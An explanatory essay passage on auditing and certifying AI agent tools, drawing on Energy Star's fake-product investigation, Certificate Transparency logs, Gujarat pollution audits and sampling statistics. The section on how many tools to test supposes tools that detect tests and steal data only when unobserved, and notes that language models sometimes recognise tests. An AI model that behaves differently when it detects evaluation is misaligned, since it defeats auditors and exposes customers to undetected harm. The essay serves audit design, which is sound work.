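Access is another obstacle. An AI auditor may need to examine a model's inner workings and training records and interview staff, whereas a pollution auditor needs to reach a chimney and a drain. Brundage and colleagues explain that developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that they can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. Even an auditor with no financial conflict could be working from whatever the developer chose to provide.

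The paper therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much an auditor had to take on trust. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company says. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors get more private information and examine the company as a whole. At the highest, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't feasible yet. A buyer could learn a good deal from seeing the level beside the audit result. Some of the paper's contributors come from organisations that test AI models, which would gain from more auditing, but the scale makes the limits of their own work easier to see.

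Paying auditors for accuracy is the hardest part of the Gujarat design to copy, because it requires a right answer to check their reports against. In Gujarat, the regulator had set a numerical limit for soot, and a second team could measure the same chimney a few days later. If two careful auditors disagree about whether a model's alignment risk is "low", a funder can't tell which of them to pay more. But it could pay for accuracy on narrower questions, such as how often one version of a model completes a defined set of harmful tasks.

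The design should work much better for agent tools. Many competent programmers could investigate a factual question such as whether an email tool sends copies to an outsider. A directory could start with these tools while the standards for judging whole models develop.

### Twenty invented products

An outsider can find out how easily a fraudster could get a badge by applying for it with something that shouldn't qualify. Re-testing existing holders doesn't reveal this. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for the US Congress, made such applications to Energy Star between June 2009 and March 2010.

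GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators invented four manufacturers, with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks. The investigators then submitted 20 imaginary products with made-up efficiency data. The programme certified 15, rejected two and hadn't responded about the other three when the investigation ended.

One certified product was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. The application described it that way, but its efficiency figures were plausible and the system was largely automated, so probably nobody read the description. Another was a "room air cleaner" whose picture showed a feather duster and fly strips attached to a space heater. A computer monitor won approval within 30 minutes. Real companies then found two of the invented firms on the programme's website and contacted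 them to place orders.

Energy Star required independent verification for only four of the 20 products. The two products it rejected were a ventilating fan, which the designated testing organisation told officials it had never tested, and a light bulb, which failed for a similar reason. But when the investigators left out the safety file number for their air cleaner, officials accepted an emailed assurance that it met the standard. Requiring an outside test helped only if somebody confirmed with the tester that the test had taken place. The customers who received Delve's disputed audit reports could have taken the same precaution.

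The investigators made up figures that met the programme's requirements, so they learned whether anyone verified the figures, not whether officials would spot a product that openly fell short. They also didn't test the checks on products already in shops. The result of 15 out of 20 isn't an estimate of how many real labels were fraudulent, since few real manufacturers were inventing their products.

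A month later, the programme's two agencies, EPA and DOE, reported in *U.S. EPA, DOE Announce Changes to Bolster ENERGY STAR Program* (2010) that 98% of products in a recent official audit had fully complied. This doesn't conflict with GAO's figure, because the audit covered products that real manufacturers were selling, while GAO tested what would happen if someone lied. A badge can have a high pass rate simply because few fraudsters have tried to get it yet.

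The same announcement ended automated approval and required manufacturers to submit complete laboratory reports. New partners could no longer download the certification logo before EPA had approved one of their products. GAO found in a follow-up that, from 1 January 2011, an independent body had to certify products before they could carry the label.

ENERGY STAR now relies on more than 20 certification bodies and 500 laboratories. In many product categories, the certification bodies must re-test at least 10% of models each year. EPA can nominate up to half of these, for instance when it suspects a problem, and the certification body picks the rest at random. According to ENERGY STAR's *Verification Testing Roles and Responsibilities*, certification bodies must report a failure to EPA within two business days. A manufacturer can dispute the result before losing the label. EPA lists disqualified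 products publicly, searches the web for sellers still using the logo on them, and more closely supervises light-bulb makers with high failure rates.

One remaining weakness is that the certification bodies that approve products also organise the re-tests. A body could end up checking a product it had approved, and a failure would reflect badly on it. In Gujarat, by contrast, separate institutions repeated the auditors' measurements.

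### Public logs

GAO could find wrongly granted labels only by obtaining some itself. But anyone can look for wrongly issued website certificates in a public record called Certificate Transparency. Certificate authorities submit the certificates they issue to several independent logs, and browsers such as Chrome and Safari help enforce this by rejecting certificates without evidence of logging.

The logs are append-only, so the operator can add entries but can't remove or change any without leaving evidence. The software hashes each certificate, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left, which the operator signs. Changing any old certificate would change this final hash and expose the edit. The structure also keeps proofs short. Proving that a certificate is in a log of a billion takes about 30 hashes.

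Two kinds of program, auditors and monitors, check the logs. MIT's *6.824 Certificate Transparency FAQ* explains that an auditor checks that a log is trustworthy by requesting proof that the log contains a certificate and that its latest version extends earlier ones. A monitor looks for certificates that shouldn't exist. For example, a university's monitor could collect every certificate for the university's domain and flag any that its staff hadn't requested.

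IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* states that certificate logs don't prevent wrongful issuance but allow interested parties to detect it, so someone still has to check them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address belonging to the internet company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) says the company learned of this from outsiders and found no evidence of abuse. Cloudflare runs some of these logs itself but admitted that it hadn't monitored them properly, according to iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*. Microsoft's software trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Firefox and Apple's systems didn't.

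A log for agent-tool badges could record each tool's name, its developer, the hash of the reviewed version, the reviewer, the date and any later revocation. ActiveCampaign, which owns the Postmark email service, could then set up an alert for badges granted to tools with "postmark" in their names. It knows which tools are its own, so it would be well placed to spot a badge granted to someone else's.

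The log wouldn't show what a tool did after it properly earned its badge. If a genuine developer started copying customers' mail, the entry would still be correct, and the copying would happen on computers the log doesn't cover. An outsider would have to test the tool to find it. The log would help with this too, because the outsider could draw a random sample from its complete list of badge holders instead of relying on the issuer's selection.

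### How many tools to test

Suppose a fraction *p* of badged tools would fail a test, and a tester draws *n* of them at random from a large directory. The chance that all of them pass is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If the failure rate were 5%, the chance of 59 clean results in a row would be 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or 4.8%. So after 59 clean tests, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is even lower takes more tests.

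| Clean random tests | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

These numbers hardly depend on the size of the directory, so 59 tests are about as informative for 100,000 tools as for 10,000. But the tester must fix the number in advance and can't replace a tool that fails. With one failure, the tester would need 93 tests to support the same claim of less than 5%.

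Comparing badged with unbadged tools takes more work. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 2% and an 8% failure rate, an outsider would need about 200 tools in each group. For the difference between 2% and 4%, they would need about 1,140 in each.

All of this assumes that a tool behaves the same way for a tester as for a customer. Suppose 8% of badged tools steal data, but those tools detect 90% of tests and don't steal during them. Then only 0.8% of tests will show a failure. The chance that 59 tests all come back clean rises from under 1% to 62%, and even with 299 tests it is still 9%. If those tools detected every test, testing would never reveal the theft.

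Language models sometimes recognise tests from their content, but a tool's developer can use much simpler clues. A mailbox containing ten messages, all created that morning, doesn't look like a real company's, and neither does an account that connects from the directory's own network. Energy Star's laboratories deal with a similar problem by testing products obtained "off the shelf", because a manufacturer asked for a sample could send its best one. For a tool that runs on its developer's computers, testers would need accounts with a plausible history, bought in the ordinary way and kept for months. Some could belong to real companies that agree to let testers watch where their data goes, though those companies would be taking a risk.

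### An audit plan for an agent-tool badge

An outside auditor could check a directory of 10,000 badged tools. Neither the directory nor the developers would choose the auditor, but all of them would pay into a fund that covers its fees. The auditor's work in one year might look like this.

| Check | Amount | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random re-tests | 299 badged tools and 299 similar unbadged ones | Harm that begins later, or only for certain customers |
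| Targeted re-tests | Tools with complaints, new owners or unusual updates | Problems that nobody suspects |
| Covert applications | 59 invented tools with hidden faults, and some sound ones | Changes after approval |
| Incident reports | Every report from users and developers | Harm that victims don't notice |

If each random re-test took a day, about three people could do all 598 in a year. In the earlier example, reviewing every update to the same number of tools took 125 people. Random tests can show whether the badge as a whole deserves trust, but they can't protect the customers of a bad tool that the auditor doesn't select.

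The auditor should publish the random and targeted results separately. Energy Star's 94% compliance rate probably combines the two, and since EPA may nominate products it doubts for testing, the true rate could be higher. A directory that combines its results could also make its badge look worse than it is, or hide an improvement, by following up more complaints.

The arithmetic for covert applications is the same as for re-tests. If the directory rejects all 59 faulty tools, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would approve fewer than 5% of tools with similar faults. The auditor includes sound applications because a directory could reject all the faulty ones by rejecting every applicant. A few senior people at the directory would have to know about the exercise so that they could withdraw an approved tool before a customer installed it. The reviewers must not know which applications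 are fake, or they will review those more carefully.

Incident reports should go to the auditor as well as the issuer, because TRUSTe received thousands of complaints and didn't require a single change. These reports are the only part of the plan likely to catch a tool that has behaved well for a year and harms one customer in a thousand. But the number of reports is a poor measure of safety, because popular tools attract more complaints and a directory can reduce the count by making the form hard to find.

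The published results should include the failure rates with and without the badge, the share of covert applications approved, and the time from each discovered failure to revocation. Separate figures for email tools, payment tools and other categories would keep good results in one category from hiding bad results in another. The results should also expire. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically if any of them stops being true, such as when the developer changes the model. A directory's error rate should likewise lapse if the directory replaces its reviewers with software.

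### Penalties for the issuer

Publishing a high error rate may embarrass an issuer without costing it any money. In the earlier example, an auditor earned $20,000 by passing a bad client and had a 1% chance of exposure, so a penalty would have to exceed $2 million to deter it. If outsiders re-tested 20% of its clients, as in Gujarat, and caught 80% of the bad ones they tested, the chance of exposure would rise to 16% and a penalty of just over $125,000 would be enough.

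Duflo and colleagues recommend moderate penalties and fairly frequent checks. Testing very few of an auditor's clients and making the penalty enormous might seem cheaper, but they argue that the auditor would then have more to gain from bribing the people who do the checks, and fewer people to bribe.

A penalty also has to allow for chance. If 2% of an issuer's badge holders would fail, which is a respectable record for a difficult check, a random sample of 59 would still contain at least one failure about 70% of the time. Suspending issuers after a single failure would therefore punish good ones too, and would soon drive issuers away from difficult checks. It would be fairer to require a refund of fees and a re-review of similar tools first, then bar the issuer from granting new badges if its failure rate stays above a published limit. Accepting a covert application that nobody had examined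 is different, because it shows that the issuer didn't do the check it was paid for.

Somebody needs the power to impose these penalties. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of public companies. This non-profit body would have government-approved standards and could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation. On the web, browser makers have this power, and MDN's *Certificate Transparency* says that public logs help them decide which certificate authorities to distrust. Cloudflare reported that after browsers dropped Entrust, the company arranged to supply its customers with certificates from another authority, SSL.com. The penalty therefore fell more on Entrust than on its customers.

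The companies whose agents choose tools could do the same for badges. If a directory's badged tools failed as often as unbadged ones, a developer could program its agent to ignore the badge. The directory would then have a strong commercial reason to improve its checks, even in a country with no law on the subject.
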